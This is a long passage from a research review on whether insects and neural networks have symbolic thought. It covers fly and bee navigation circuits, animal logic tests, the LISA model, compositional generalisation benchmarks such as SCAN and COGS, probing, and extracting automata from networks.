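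The dispute concerns inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A". In the simplest test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows the animal that one cup is empty. Many animals then choose the other cup. But an animal could also do this by holding two unconnected thoughts, that there may be food in the first cup and that there may be food in the second, and dropping the first thought when it sees that the first cup is empty. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. After the experimenter reveals one empty cup, the other cup in that pair must hold a reward, while each cup in the other pair only might. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point to an African grey parrot named Griffin, who chose the certain cup on nearly every trial when chance was 33%, and to more moderate success in baboons.

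Carey replies that in most species, except for adult great apes, half or more of the animals fail even the two-cup test after hundreds of trials. In the harder test, chimpanzees and children aged two and a half choose the certain cup about half the time, which is better than chance. Carey argues that the child imagines the reward in one cup of the uncertain pair, takes this for a fact, and then chooses at random between two apparently certain cups, which gives exactly 50%. On this account, the child doesn't represent "or", or even that something is merely possible. The explanation fits the chimpanzees well, but the parrot Griffin scored far too high for it to apply to him. His result is therefore stronger evidence of logic in animals than the results of all the apes that performed above chance.

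None of this tests insects directly, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not rest their case for arthropods on the cup tasks. It matters for insects because it bears on whether the features of a language of thought cluster together. If abstract content and flexible use of information regularly came with logical operators and predicates, then a bumblebee that recognises by sight what it has only touched would probably have more of a language of thought than anyone has yet tested for. But if Carey is right that animals with much larger brains can have abstract content and flexible use of information without logical operators and predicates, then the bumblebee's success is evidence that it has this ability, but little evidence that it has the other features.

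## Recordings from insect brains and the machinery that symbols would need

Behaviour rarely shows what kind of memory guides a bee home, so researchers have turned to recording from insect brains. Most of these recordings come from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, because geneticists can make only one type of its neurons glow when active, or switch only that type off. The relevant circuits lie in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain important for navigation.

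### How a fly represents a direction

Neurons called EPG cells serve as the fly's compass. They form a ring in which neighbouring cells correspond to neighbouring directions. At any moment one cluster of cells is active, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

The compass gives the direction the fly is facing, but wind can push a flying insect sideways, so to find its way back it also needs to know which way it has travelled. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found a second set of neurons, called hΔB cells, that track the direction of travel. They tethered flies inside a cylinder of lights, where a bright dot acted as a distant landmark and moved as the fly steered. Below it, a field of dimmer dots drifted past as the ground would if the fly were travelling in a chosen direction. The bump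 in the hΔB cells moved away from the compass bump by the angle between the fly's heading and its simulated travel. If the compass bump was at north and the dots simulated travel to the fly's right, the hΔB bump was at east.

The circuit computes this direction in four steps:

1. Motion-sensitive neurons measure how fast the fly is moving along four diagonals relative to its body: front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right.
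2. Four groups of intermediate cells, one for each diagonal, receive copies of the compass bump in the form of a smooth wave. The faster the fly moves along a group's diagonal, the taller that group's wave.
3. The wiring shifts each wave sideways, so that it peaks at the compass direction in which its diagonal points.
4. The hΔB cells add up the four waves, position by position.

This works because a cosine-shaped wave can represent a vector. The position of its peak gives the vector's angle, and its height gives the vector's length. Adding two such waves produces a third that represents the sum of the two vectors.

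Suppose the fly faces north and drifts to its right at a speed of 1. Its speed along each of the two right-hand diagonals is cos 45°, or about 0.71, and the left-hand diagonals contribute nothing. The circuit therefore adds a vector of length 0.71 pointing north-east to one of the same length pointing south-east, which gives a vector of length 1 pointing east. If the fly turns to face east and still drifts to its right, the four waves keep their heights but all shift by 90 degrees, so the sum points south. Lyu and colleagues used the measured heights of the real waves to calculate where the hΔB bump should be. The calculation had no adjustable numbers, and it agreed closely with the recordings.

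Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, studied the same circuit in walking flies. They found that an intermediate cell's firing rate rises with speed, and rises more steeply when the fly faces the cell's preferred direction, which suggests that the cell multiplies the two signals. They also built a 79-neuron model using connection strengths from a connectome, a map of a brain's neural connections. The model's bump followed the direction of travel, but no longer did so reliably when they removed the sideways shift or left out some of the intermediate cells. In real flies the diagonals are only approximate, at about 31 and 137 degrees from straight ahead.

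### Adding two legs of a journey

These recordings concern the fly's current direction of travel. To get home, an insect also has to remember how far it has gone in each direction. Stone and colleagues (2017) proposed a mechanism for this in a model based on the anatomy of the bee's central complex and on recordings from its neurons. According to *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, one population of cells in the model signals the heading along eight axes, 45 degrees apart, and another accumulates a speed signal weighted by that heading. The insect's memory of the way home is then a wave across columns of cells, whose peak gives the direction and whose height gives the distance.

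Take a bee that flies 50 metres north and then 120 metres east. Stone and colleagues' model uses two sets of eight columns, but one set is enough to show the arithmetic. Each leg adds its length, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the leg and the column's direction:

| Column's direction | 50 m north | 120 m east | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° (north) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 45° | 35 | 85 | 120 |
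| 90° (east) | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 135° | −35 | 85 | 50 |
| 180° (south) | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| 225° | −35 | −85 | −120 |
| 270° (west) | 0 | −120 | −120 |
| 315° | 35 | −85 | −50 |

The two highest columns are equal, so the peak lies halfway between them, at about 67.5 degrees. Squaring the eight sums, adding them, dividing by four and taking the square root gives the height of the wave, which is 130. The bee is therefore 130 metres from the hive, a little north of east, and has to fly the same distance in the opposite direction, at about 247.5 degrees. Since neurons cannot fire at negative rates, a brain would have to carry this wave on top of steady background activity.

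*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* describes how the model steers the bee home without calculating a square root. Offset connections between the columns compare the bee's current heading with the direction of home and steer it accordingly. As the bee flies back, it adds the opposite wave to its memory, which is flat when the bee reaches home.

The fly recordings make this model more plausible but do not confirm it, because they show a signal for current travel, not a stored distance. The bump of activity in the hΔB neurons grew taller with speed, but mainly when the simulated travel was forwards. A later stage of processing would have to correct for this before an insect could add up its journey accurately.

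### Are the vectors symbols?

Lyu and colleagues also tested the parts' causal roles. For technical reasons they observed another set of cells, which get their main input from hΔB cells and whose bump also follows the direction of travel. When they blocked the output of the compass cells, the bump survived but no longer followed the landmark. When they excited the backward-pointing groups or inhibited the forward-pointing ones, the bump moved to roughly the opposite side from the heading, as vector addition predicts. About 70% of the flies bred for the in-flight experiments flew too poorly to use, so those results come from a selected minority, but the shifts were large and did not appear in control flies.

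Lu and colleagues linked the circuit to behaviour. Flies walked in darkness around a ring-shaped channel, and for five minutes the experimenters activated a fly's sugar-sensing neurons whenever it entered a certain zone. Afterwards, normal flies that had wandered a full lap away often searched back and forth around that zone. Flies whose forward-pointing cells had been disturbed also searched, but frequently in the wrong place, so the disturbance seems to have affected their estimate of where the food was.

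Together, these experiments are good evidence for the encoding and causal claims if both are about vectors. They would support the same claims about symbols only if the vectors were built from discrete items, which they don't appear to be. The circuit does have something like roles and fillers, since each group of intermediate cells represents a diagonal and the height of its wave represents how fast the fly is moving along it. It also multiplies one pattern by another, as a tensor product does to bind an item to a position. But the heading and the speed both vary continuously, and nothing in the recordings suggests that the circuit sorts them into a fixed vocabulary.

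The home vector is even further from having constituents. After the flight in the table, the bee's memory is the same as if it had flown 130 metres in a straight line, or had flown the two legs in the reverse order. No calculation can recover the legs from their sum. A network that reverses lists would need this information, but an insect on its way home does not. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* distinguishes models that store the home vector as two independent components, including Stone and colleagues', from models that store it as a single vector. But those components are distances along fixed axes, like a pair of coordinates, and do not correspond to legs of the journey or places on it.

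Gallistel's case for symbols in insects rests more on how they reuse stored quantities, and the evidence from circuits supports that part of his case better. Ishida, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*, found a class of wind-sensitive fly neurons that can reverse a vector. When air hits the fly from the front, the neurons' waves of activity line up with the compass bump, and when it comes from behind, the waves move to the opposite side. The neurons reverse the vector by producing a second type of electrical spike when other neurons strongly inhibit them.

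The extra step that Carruthers's second inference needs for the flight home is also a vector reversal. The fly's neurons reverse the direction of a puff of air, and we don't have to suppose that they represent the air and the fly as subject and object.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, describe a circuit in the fly that compares the direction the fly is facing with the direction it is trying to go, both relative to the outside world, and produces a signal to turn. The same direction can be a heading at one time and a goal at another. A fly that can face north while aiming east can presumably face east while aiming north, which is a modest form of systematicity. The circuit also provides some of the separation Carruthers wanted between what an animal takes to be the case and what it is trying to bring about.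 But a circuit with one dial for heading and another for goal would have both features, and in the fly's circuit a direction can fill only those two roles.

A richer structure would need several stored vectors and a way of choosing among them. Patel, Roberts and colleagues found in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024) that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar location to get home. The researchers describe these abilities as requirements of a "vector-based mental map". The description seems apt, because vectors attached to recognisable places can represent where things are without applying a predicate to anything.

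To recall the right vector, a bee needs some link between a place and its vector, and that link is a better candidate for a symbol than the vector itself. An internal item that stood for a feeder and stayed the same whether the bee was flying there, flying home or planning a shortcut would meet this report's definition. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* discusses the idea that the mushroom bodies store vectors and return them to the central complex, and identifies neurons that could carry them. If the idea is right, these neurons should connect to the central complex column by column, so that a recalled wave arrives with its peak in the right place. A wiring map detailed enough to show individual connections could test this, but it would not show whether the memory is labelled by a symbol or just by the view that triggers it.

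### Does a language of thought need a digital brain?

The absence of symbols from one navigation circuit would matter less if brains in general had the components to build them. Kazanina and Poeppel (2023), in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, argue that they do. Their evidence comes from rodents, whose brains contain cells specialised for different aspects of space. A border cell, for example, fires when the animal is right next to something that blocks its path. It responds in both square and circular enclosures, and to a new wall placed inside the enclosure as well as to the outer walls.

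Kazanina and Poeppel treat such a cell as a predicate, BOUNDARY(X), which is true when there is a boundary at location X. They argue that the cell's response is abstract, because physically different boundaries can trigger it, and that the predicate is independent of its argument. They conclude only that brains can implement the kinds of representation and computation that a language of thought requires, not that all thought is spatial.

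The example shows that a single neuron can respond to an abstract property, but it is less convincing as an example of a predicate with an argument. X refers to whatever place the cell's receptive field covers, so the cell seems to represent "boundary" and "here" as a single unit, much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A and B". Better evidence would be a single BOUNDARY signal that the brain combines with separate signals for different locations, including places where the animal is not. If responding to an abstract property were enough to make a cell a predicate, the fly's compass cells would qualify too, and the language of thought would be a much weaker hypothesis than its defenders intend.

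In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini distinguishes a Classical version of the language of thought hypothesis, in which the representations and computations are digital, from a Nonclassical version, in which they are language-like but not digital. He argues that a system can't follow an algorithm unless its components are organised to process the right kind of representation. This is his answer to defenders of the Classical version, who often reply to neuroscientists that neurons are only the hardware. An ordinary computer, for instance, needs a digital code, memory registers separate from its processors, and processors that respond to instructions. Piccinini argues that nervous systems don't work this way and that neuroscience therefore rules out the Classical version.

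Gallistel has suggested that RNA molecules inside neurons might store digital data. RNA has a digital structure, but the brain would also need a way to turn trains of spikes into the right molecules, find those molecules when it needed them, and turn them back into spikes. Without an account of those steps, the proposal describes how neurons might store data but not how the brain would compute with it.

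Piccinini's argument is strong against the idea that the brain runs stored programs, but weaker against the classical claim as this report defines it, because a device can meet that definition without a program or a central processor. The fact that neural activity is continuous doesn't help the argument much. Voltages in a computer chip are also continuous, and the chip is digital because its circuits push them towards two levels. Ruling out the classical claim would require showing that no population of neurons settles into discrete states and passes them on as such. The evidence from the fly's navigation circuit does favour Piccinini, since small differences in the position and height of a wave carry information that rounding would destroy.

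The Nonclassical version offers little support for the claim that insects have a language of thought. Piccinini accepts that neural representations are compositional, but he counts them as language-like only if they include parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into something like sentences. He finds good evidence for this only in the human thinking that supports and draws on natural language.

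### What has to be added to binding

Another way to find out what symbolic thought requires is to remove parts from a model that has it. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (Hummel and Heaton, 2025) does this with LISA, a network model of human reasoning by analogy. LISA relies on dynamic binding, joining roles to fillers temporarily without changing either, and it does this through the timing of its units' firing. To represent that a lion is larger than a monkey, LISA fires the units for "larger" and "lion" together, and the units for "smaller" and "monkey" together at a different moment. Swapping the two animals' roles represents that the monkey is larger.

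Hummel and Heaton kept the model's dynamic binding and removed one or both of two other abilities. The first is representing relations, by tying "larger: box" and "smaller: toy" into a single structure. They removed it by replacing the relation with two separate facts, that the box is large and the toy is small. The second is structure mapping, which means working out which parts of a new situation correspond to which parts of a remembered one and using those matches to find others. They removed it by stopping the model from learning the correspondences.

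Each version had to decide whether a possible action applied to an object, on the basis of one remembered example:

| Abilities of the model | Walk on a new table | Put a toy on a box | Use a stick to get termites | Fill an unfamiliar coffee maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Binding and relations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Binding and mapping | Yes | No | Yes | No |
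| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are 16 of the 17 simulations. In the remaining one, the binding-only model had relations in its memory but not in its perception, and it again failed the toy problem.

In the toy problem, the model's memory held that a mouse could go on top of a breadbox and that a fork, also small, could not go on top of another object. Hummel and Heaton set the features so that the toy resembled the fork more than the mouse. A model with separate facts about size relied on this resemblance and gave the wrong answer, whereas a model with relations matched "toy smaller than box" as a whole to "mouse smaller than breadbox" and reached the right one.

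The models predictably failed at tasks built to require what they lacked, and Hummel and Heaton say the results of the hardest task were exactly as they expected. The finding that neither ability could make up for the absence of the other is more informative, but it holds only for LISA, whose features they chose by hand. A differently organised network might solve the same problems another way. The interpretation also depends on what they mean by "symbolic". Within a remembered situation, even the binding-only model has one unit for each object and one for each predicate, and reuses those units wherever that object or predicate occurs. By this report's definition, it already has symbols but lacks the ability to build relations out of them.

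Hummel and Heaton credit fruit flies and bumblebees with dynamic binding but not with symbolic thought. Part of their evidence for binding is the synchronised firing that researchers have observed in insect brains, especially when insects process smells. This evidence is fairly weak, since neurons that share an input may fire together whether or not the timing binds anything. They are also tempted to credit bumblebees with representing relations, because bees respond to some spatial relations between nearby objects. The high-speed video of bees inspecting only the lower part of a pattern is a reason to be cautious about doing so.

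Their analysis of relations to the self is more useful for insects. To pick up a glass, a person needs the distance between the glass and the hand. Because one of the two is always the hand, the brain can leave it out and represent the relation as a property of the glass alone, its "hand-distance". The same applies to a bee's vector from the hive, as long as the hive is always one end of it.

If insects lack relations and structure mapping, having few neurons is probably not the only reason. Judging by Hummel and Heaton's description, the version of LISA that solved the coffee-maker problem used fewer than a hundred units to represent both the new machine and the remembered one. But they designed those units and specified their connections for that one problem. The simulations don't show how an animal or a network could acquire such an organisation from experience, or whether the organisation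 would then extend to new combinations.

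## Tests of whether small networks generalise to new combinations

To find out whether a network can learn from examples how to combine parts, researchers usually train it on some combinations, such as red squares and blue circles, and test it on new combinations of the same parts, such as blue squares. If it succeeds, they infer that it represents the parts separately and has a general way of combining them, and if it fails, that it doesn't. Evans's test of a speaker who has met a new name in only one sentence works the same way.

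Neither success nor failure on these tests reliably shows whether a network has compositional symbols. A network can succeed because the test items overlap with its training data more than they appear to. This is hard to rule out for large language models because, as *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out, the contents of their training sets are largely unknown, whereas the builders of a small network can list every example it received. A network may fail because its decoder cannot express the answer, even though its hidden states hold the right parts in the right roles. It may also fail because the training examples fit a narrower rule as well as the one the experimenters intended. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, cite several studies in which compositional representations did not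 lead to compositional behaviour.

### Learning "same" without a symbol for it

In 1998 and 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that common types of neural network cannot learn even very simple rules in a general form. For his best-known evidence, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", or ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants could then tell the two patterns apart in strings of new syllables. According to *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020), Marcus and his colleagues argued that a broad class of recurrent networks could not do this, and concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations.

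A network with one input unit for each syllable illustrates the difficulty. Training changes a connection only if the unit it comes from is active. If the syllable "wo" never occurs in training, the weights from its unit keep their random starting values, and nothing the network has learned about "ga" and "ti" carries over to it. Geiger and colleagues accept this point, support it with a mathematical argument, and extend it to networks whose input units each stand for a property, such as a colour or a shape.

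Geiger and colleagues also found that the limitation depends on how the items are encoded. When they instead gave each item a random vector, or a vector shaped by earlier training on another task, nearly every input unit was active for every item. Training therefore adjusted all the weights, including those that a new item would use. The networks learned to tell pairs of identical items from pairs of different ones, even when tested on items that had never occurred in training. They also learned ABA sequences from correct examples alone. A network trained only on single pairs could judge whether two pairs showed the same relation.

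Geiger and colleagues had to change the standard design for the ABA task. A recurrent network that predicts the next item normally chooses from a fixed list of items it was built with, so it cannot produce an unfamiliar one, whatever its hidden state contains. An experimenter who overlooked this would record a failure to learn the rule when the network had no way to give the answer.

Marcus's claim therefore holds for some networks but not for networks in general. The result does not settle whether the successful networks have a symbol for "same", because a network that measures how close two vectors are would also pass. Similarly, a fading response to recent stimuli could explain how bees learn sameness. It would be worth testing whether the successful networks make mistakes when two different items have nearly identical vectors, as a network that measures closeness should.

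### SCAN and the verb "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a more precise test using SCAN, a small artificial language of commands. The network reads a command and produces a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Thirteen words and a few rules generate 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network designs, training each five times for every experiment.

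The first experiment used a random 80% of the commands for training and the rest for testing. The best design scored 99.8%. The design that did best across all the experiments scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, and about 54% after training on 2%. A random choice leaves few real gaps in the training set, so a network could do well by joining familiar halves without mastering the rules. Even the 2% training set contained every test command without "and" or "after", either alone or as half of a longer command, an average of eight times each.

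Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing "jump" from the training data, except "jump" on its own. The networks still saw that word very often, and they learned all the other combinations, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The best design carried out only 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands correctly.

The network scored 90% in the same experiment with "turn left". Lake and Baroni attribute this to the action LTURN also appearing in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which lets the network learn how to use it in a sequence. JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, all 45 errors were on joined commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who had grasped the rule would be very unlikely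 to make that mistake, so even a high score here is poor evidence that the network has learned the rule.

The low score for "jump" is also less informative than it looks. Lake and Baroni compared hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The hidden state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one for "look", but the closest match to "jump" was only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, and its training data gave it little basis for doing so. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, the score on the remaining ones rose to 38%. With 32 added, it rose to 88%. They point out that a system with a rule would not need so many examples.

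A further experiment tested commands that called for longer action sequences than any in training. The best network scored 20.8%. Its score rose to 60.2% when the researchers prevented it from stopping too early, so about half of its original errors came from ending the sequence too soon.

Later work weakened both inferences further. Baroni's review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that newer recurrent networks still scored only 12.5% on the "jump" test. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, generalised better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, a sign that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that some very simple models could score well on SCAN without using composition "in any interesting way".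 A model can ignore dependencies among its own outputs without lowering its SCAN score.

The most important follow-up changed only the training data. SCAN has three other verbs that behave like "jump". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added many invented verbs that followed the same rules, and removed other examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only on its own. With enough extra verbs, standard recurrent networks and transformers scored close to 100%, but they struggled when most of the new verbs appeared in only one or very few commands each.

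Patel and colleagues also trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then trained it further on the original SCAN data. When they let all the weights change in the second stage, the network did very badly on "jump". When they froze the main body of the network and let only the word vectors and the output layer change, it did almost perfectly. The second-stage data and the test were the same in both cases. A network can therefore score low on SCAN even if suitable training would enable it to apply the rules to a new verb.

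### COGS and phrases in new positions

SCAN covers very little grammar. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate sentences from a fragment of English into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes a formula meaning that there is a cat, x_1, and that x_1 is the agent of a smiling event, x_2. The numbers are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test covers 21 kinds of new combination.

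Most of these tests require lexical generalisation, which means interpreting a familiar word in a position where it has not occurred before. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. The other three require structural generalisation. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training.

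Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds but averaged 16–35% on the new combinations. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples often got quite different scores. The networks failed almost completely at structural generalisation. Kim and Linzen concluded that a network would need a stronger built-in bias towards structure.

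Csordás and colleagues weakened this conclusion when they raised the overall score from 35% to 81%, mainly by training for longer and changing how the network encodes word positions. But 18 of the 21 kinds of combination are lexical, so a network could score 86% without any structural generalisation. The improved network still scored zero on all three structural kinds. Even the lexical successes may require little more than learning to fill fixed templates, which is how *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS.

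Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced much of the structural failure to the format of the answers. In the training set, "on the plate" never modifies a subject, so it never appears with a low number such as x_1. The networks learned this accidental restriction along with the grammar. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted the filler word "um", which shifted the numbers without adding new meanings. A transformer's score on modified subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. For deeper nesting, they joined existing training examples end to end, which gave the networks longer outputs but no deeper structures to train on. The networks then generalised well to new depths.

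The format had also helped the networks. Their performance fell when Wu and colleagues replaced the position numbers with random ones, although this doesn't change a formula's meaning. The benchmark had therefore understated the networks' ability at one part of the task and overstated it at another.

Some researchers doubt that structural generalisation in COGS is a fair test. Atticus Geiger and others proposed in 2019 that a fair training set should show each operation with every type of input it takes in the test, which the COGS training set does not do. Wu and colleagues add that many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has seen modified objects but never a modified subject could reasonably infer that only objects take modifiers.

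Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict. They point out that people can understand a long sentence about a hedgehog even though its subject has a structure they have probably never met before. But adult readers have met an enormous variety of subjects and objects, so the example doesn't show that a person who had learned English only from the COGS training set would do any better than the networks.

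### Which training conditions produce success

Experiments by Moisio and colleagues suggest that variety is what matters. Wu and colleagues had raised the score on modified subjects to 24.7% by adding phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. When Moisio and colleagues added these phrases to subjects alone, the score was 0.2%, compared with 32.0% when the phrases appeared in both places. If the position numbers had been the main obstacle, adding the phrases to subjects alone should have worked equally well.

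They propose that the network needs to see many kinds of noun phrase doing the same jobs, so that it learns to treat noun phrases as interchangeable. They call the number of kinds "type diversity". To test the idea, they added one kind of variety after another to COGS, each time keeping the earlier additions, and measured how well small transformers interpreted subjects such as "the cake on the plate":

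| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---:|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| "Eating a bone" and similar phrases, in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

In the first row, extra data without extra variety made no difference. Verb tenses add variety, but not to noun phrases, and the small rise they produced is well within the variation between runs. The last step is harder to interpret because the invented phrases have the form "the dog a2 a deck", with the same word order as "the dog on a deck", so they resemble the test phrases more closely than the other additions do. The score of 69% with plurals is therefore a safer measure of how much ordinary variety can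 help.

Moisio and colleagues also made 120 versions of SCAN, with different numbers of verbs, verb-phrase patterns and command patterns, and trained transformers of about a million weights on them. At all three levels, accuracy on a new item rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as the number of similar items increased, so new structures were no harder than new words when variety was equal. However, more variety at one level could lower accuracy at another. When there were already plenty of verbs, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns lowered the score for "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because the training set stayed the same size and contained fewer examples of each pattern.

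Networks that process images behave similarly. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts in basic settings, and that generalisation improved when the training data contained more concepts, even when the number of examples stayed the same. Geiger and colleagues note that animals' ability to extend "same" and "different" to new stimuli also depends heavily on how varied the training stimuli were.

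Variety may help because it forces a network to form a general category, such as "verb" or "noun phrase", and to apply its rules to anything in that category. It may also help just by making a new item more likely to resemble something the network can already handle. Patel and colleagues found that the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the number of verbs increased, which is consistent with both explanations. A Classical system might fail to recognise "jump" as a verb, but once it did, it should apply every rule to it equally well. If the network instead depends on resemblance, its accuracy should vary gradually with how close the new vector is to the old ones. Researchers could test this in a trained network by moving the vector for "jump" towards the other verbs in small steps and recording when the network starts to carry out each command correctly.

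### Practice across many small grammars

Another way to change the training is to give a network practice at generalising. Lake and Baroni did this in a 2023 paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain the general method, which researchers call meta-learning:

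1. The network receives a few examples from a small artificial language, together with a new expression to interpret.
2. Training adjusts its weights to improve its answer.
3. The next task uses a different language, and the process repeats many times.
4. In the test, the network receives examples from a language it has never met and has to interpret new expressions without any change to its weights.

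Suppose in one language "dax" means RED, "lug" means BLUE and "dax fep" means RED RED RED. The network has to work out that "lug fep" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. In the next language, "dax" might mean GREEN and "fep" might mean "twice". Memorising these meanings is useless because they keep changing, but a way of working them out from the examples and recombining them stays useful across languages.

Griffiths and colleagues report that this kind of training has made even small networks better at inferring and combining rules, without built-in symbols or changes to the standard designs. The training often aims to match people, who sometimes use shortcuts instead of following the rules. Griffiths and colleagues say that networks trained in this way capture the variety of human responses better than purely symbolic models do.

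The method shows that standard networks can generalise compositionally, but the problem of overlap between training and test remains at the level of whole languages. Although the words and meanings in the test language are new, the language usually comes from the same family as the training languages. To find out how general the learned procedure is, researchers would have to test it on languages that combine words in ways that none of the training languages did. Russin and colleagues suggest that learning to predict ordinary text also works partly as meta-learning. If so, the same question arises for large language models.

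### What Griffiths and colleagues conclude

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that these advances undermine the behavioural case for symbols in the human mind. People combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, and cognitive scientists have long treated these abilities as signs of symbols. Modern networks show similar abilities, so we can no longer infer from them what is happening inside a system.

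Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols, because the networks acquired these abilities by training on data that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, computer code and artificial grammars. They suggest that symbols belong to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. The processes that solve it belong to the algorithmic level, and these might only approximate a symbolic system. For example, the rules of SCAN determine which answers are right, whether or not a network trained on SCAN represents those rules.

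An implementationalist can accept all of this and reply that a network which masters a symbolic task probably implements a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they expect the truth to lie between full implementation and the elimination of symbols. Their argument rules out one kind of evidence, and they don't propose another to replace it.

They propose four lines of research to fill the gap. The first is to design tasks unlike anything in the training data and compare people and networks on their errors and uncertainty as well as their accuracy. The second is to study the networks' internal mechanisms, including by intervening on them. The third is to train networks on the kind and amount of experience that children get, since networks trained on such data do not yet show strong symbolic abilities. The fourth is to develop models that predict human behaviour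 in detail and whose inner workings researchers can treat as hypotheses about the mind.

The third line also bears on insects. Griffiths and colleagues ask whether a network needs extensive experience with symbolic systems to develop compositional abilities. A honeybee gets nothing like the thousands of grammatical examples in SCAN. If bees could recombine what they had learned in the way these tests require, such training could not explain it, and the organisation responsible would have to come largely from evolution.

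## Fitting a symbolic description to a network's internal states

Researchers can inspect every number in a small network's hidden state, whereas tests of generalisation measure only its outputs. They can propose a symbolic description of those numbers and measure how well it fits. A good fit would support the encoding claim, that the symbolic structure can be recovered from the network's internal states. The main risk is that a flexible enough description will fit almost any network, including one that has learned nothing.

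### Probes

The simplest description of this kind covers a single variable. To find out whether the list-reversing network stores the third letter, a researcher can record its hidden state for thousands of lists, train a probe to predict the third letter from that state alone, and test the probe on new lists. Most probes are linear. For each possible letter, a linear probe uses a separate set of weights to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, then predicts the letter with the highest sum.

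According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether they could read grammatical categories or sentence length out of a network's layers, and they found many kinds of information there. It is less clear what follows from these findings, because a probe can succeed by learning the task itself or by reading information that the network never uses, as with the network that kept a scrambled second copy of its list.

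Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for the second problem. They gave every word a random label and trained the same type of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorising them, so its score on real labels is weak evidence about the network. Another check is to probe a network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes for grammar did surprisingly well on untrained recurrent networks, although the effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. An untrained recurrent network still mixes every word it reads into its hidden state, so a probe can recover information about those words.

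### Extracting a finite automaton

A probe also leaves out how the hidden state changes as the network reads. A finite automaton describes these changes with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, EVEN and ODD. Each 1 switches it to the other state, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged. If a trained network worked like this, it would have discrete internal states and process them by explicit rules.

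Giles and colleagues (1992) looked for such machines in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained small recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to simple grammars, and then extracted an automaton from each network as follows:

1. Divide the range of each unit's activity into equal intervals, which cuts the space of possible hidden states into a grid of cells. Three units with two intervals each give eight cells, and with five intervals each they give 125.
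2. Start the network in its initial state and note the cell.
3. Feed it a 0 and, separately, a 1, and draw an arrow to the cell where each one leads.
4. Repeat from every newly reached cell until no new ones turn up.
5. Merge any states that never lead to different verdicts on a string.

For well-trained networks, the extracted machines reduced to the smallest automaton for the grammar. Some classified new strings better than the networks they came from, probably because rounding the hidden state to a cell at every step removes small errors that would otherwise build up.

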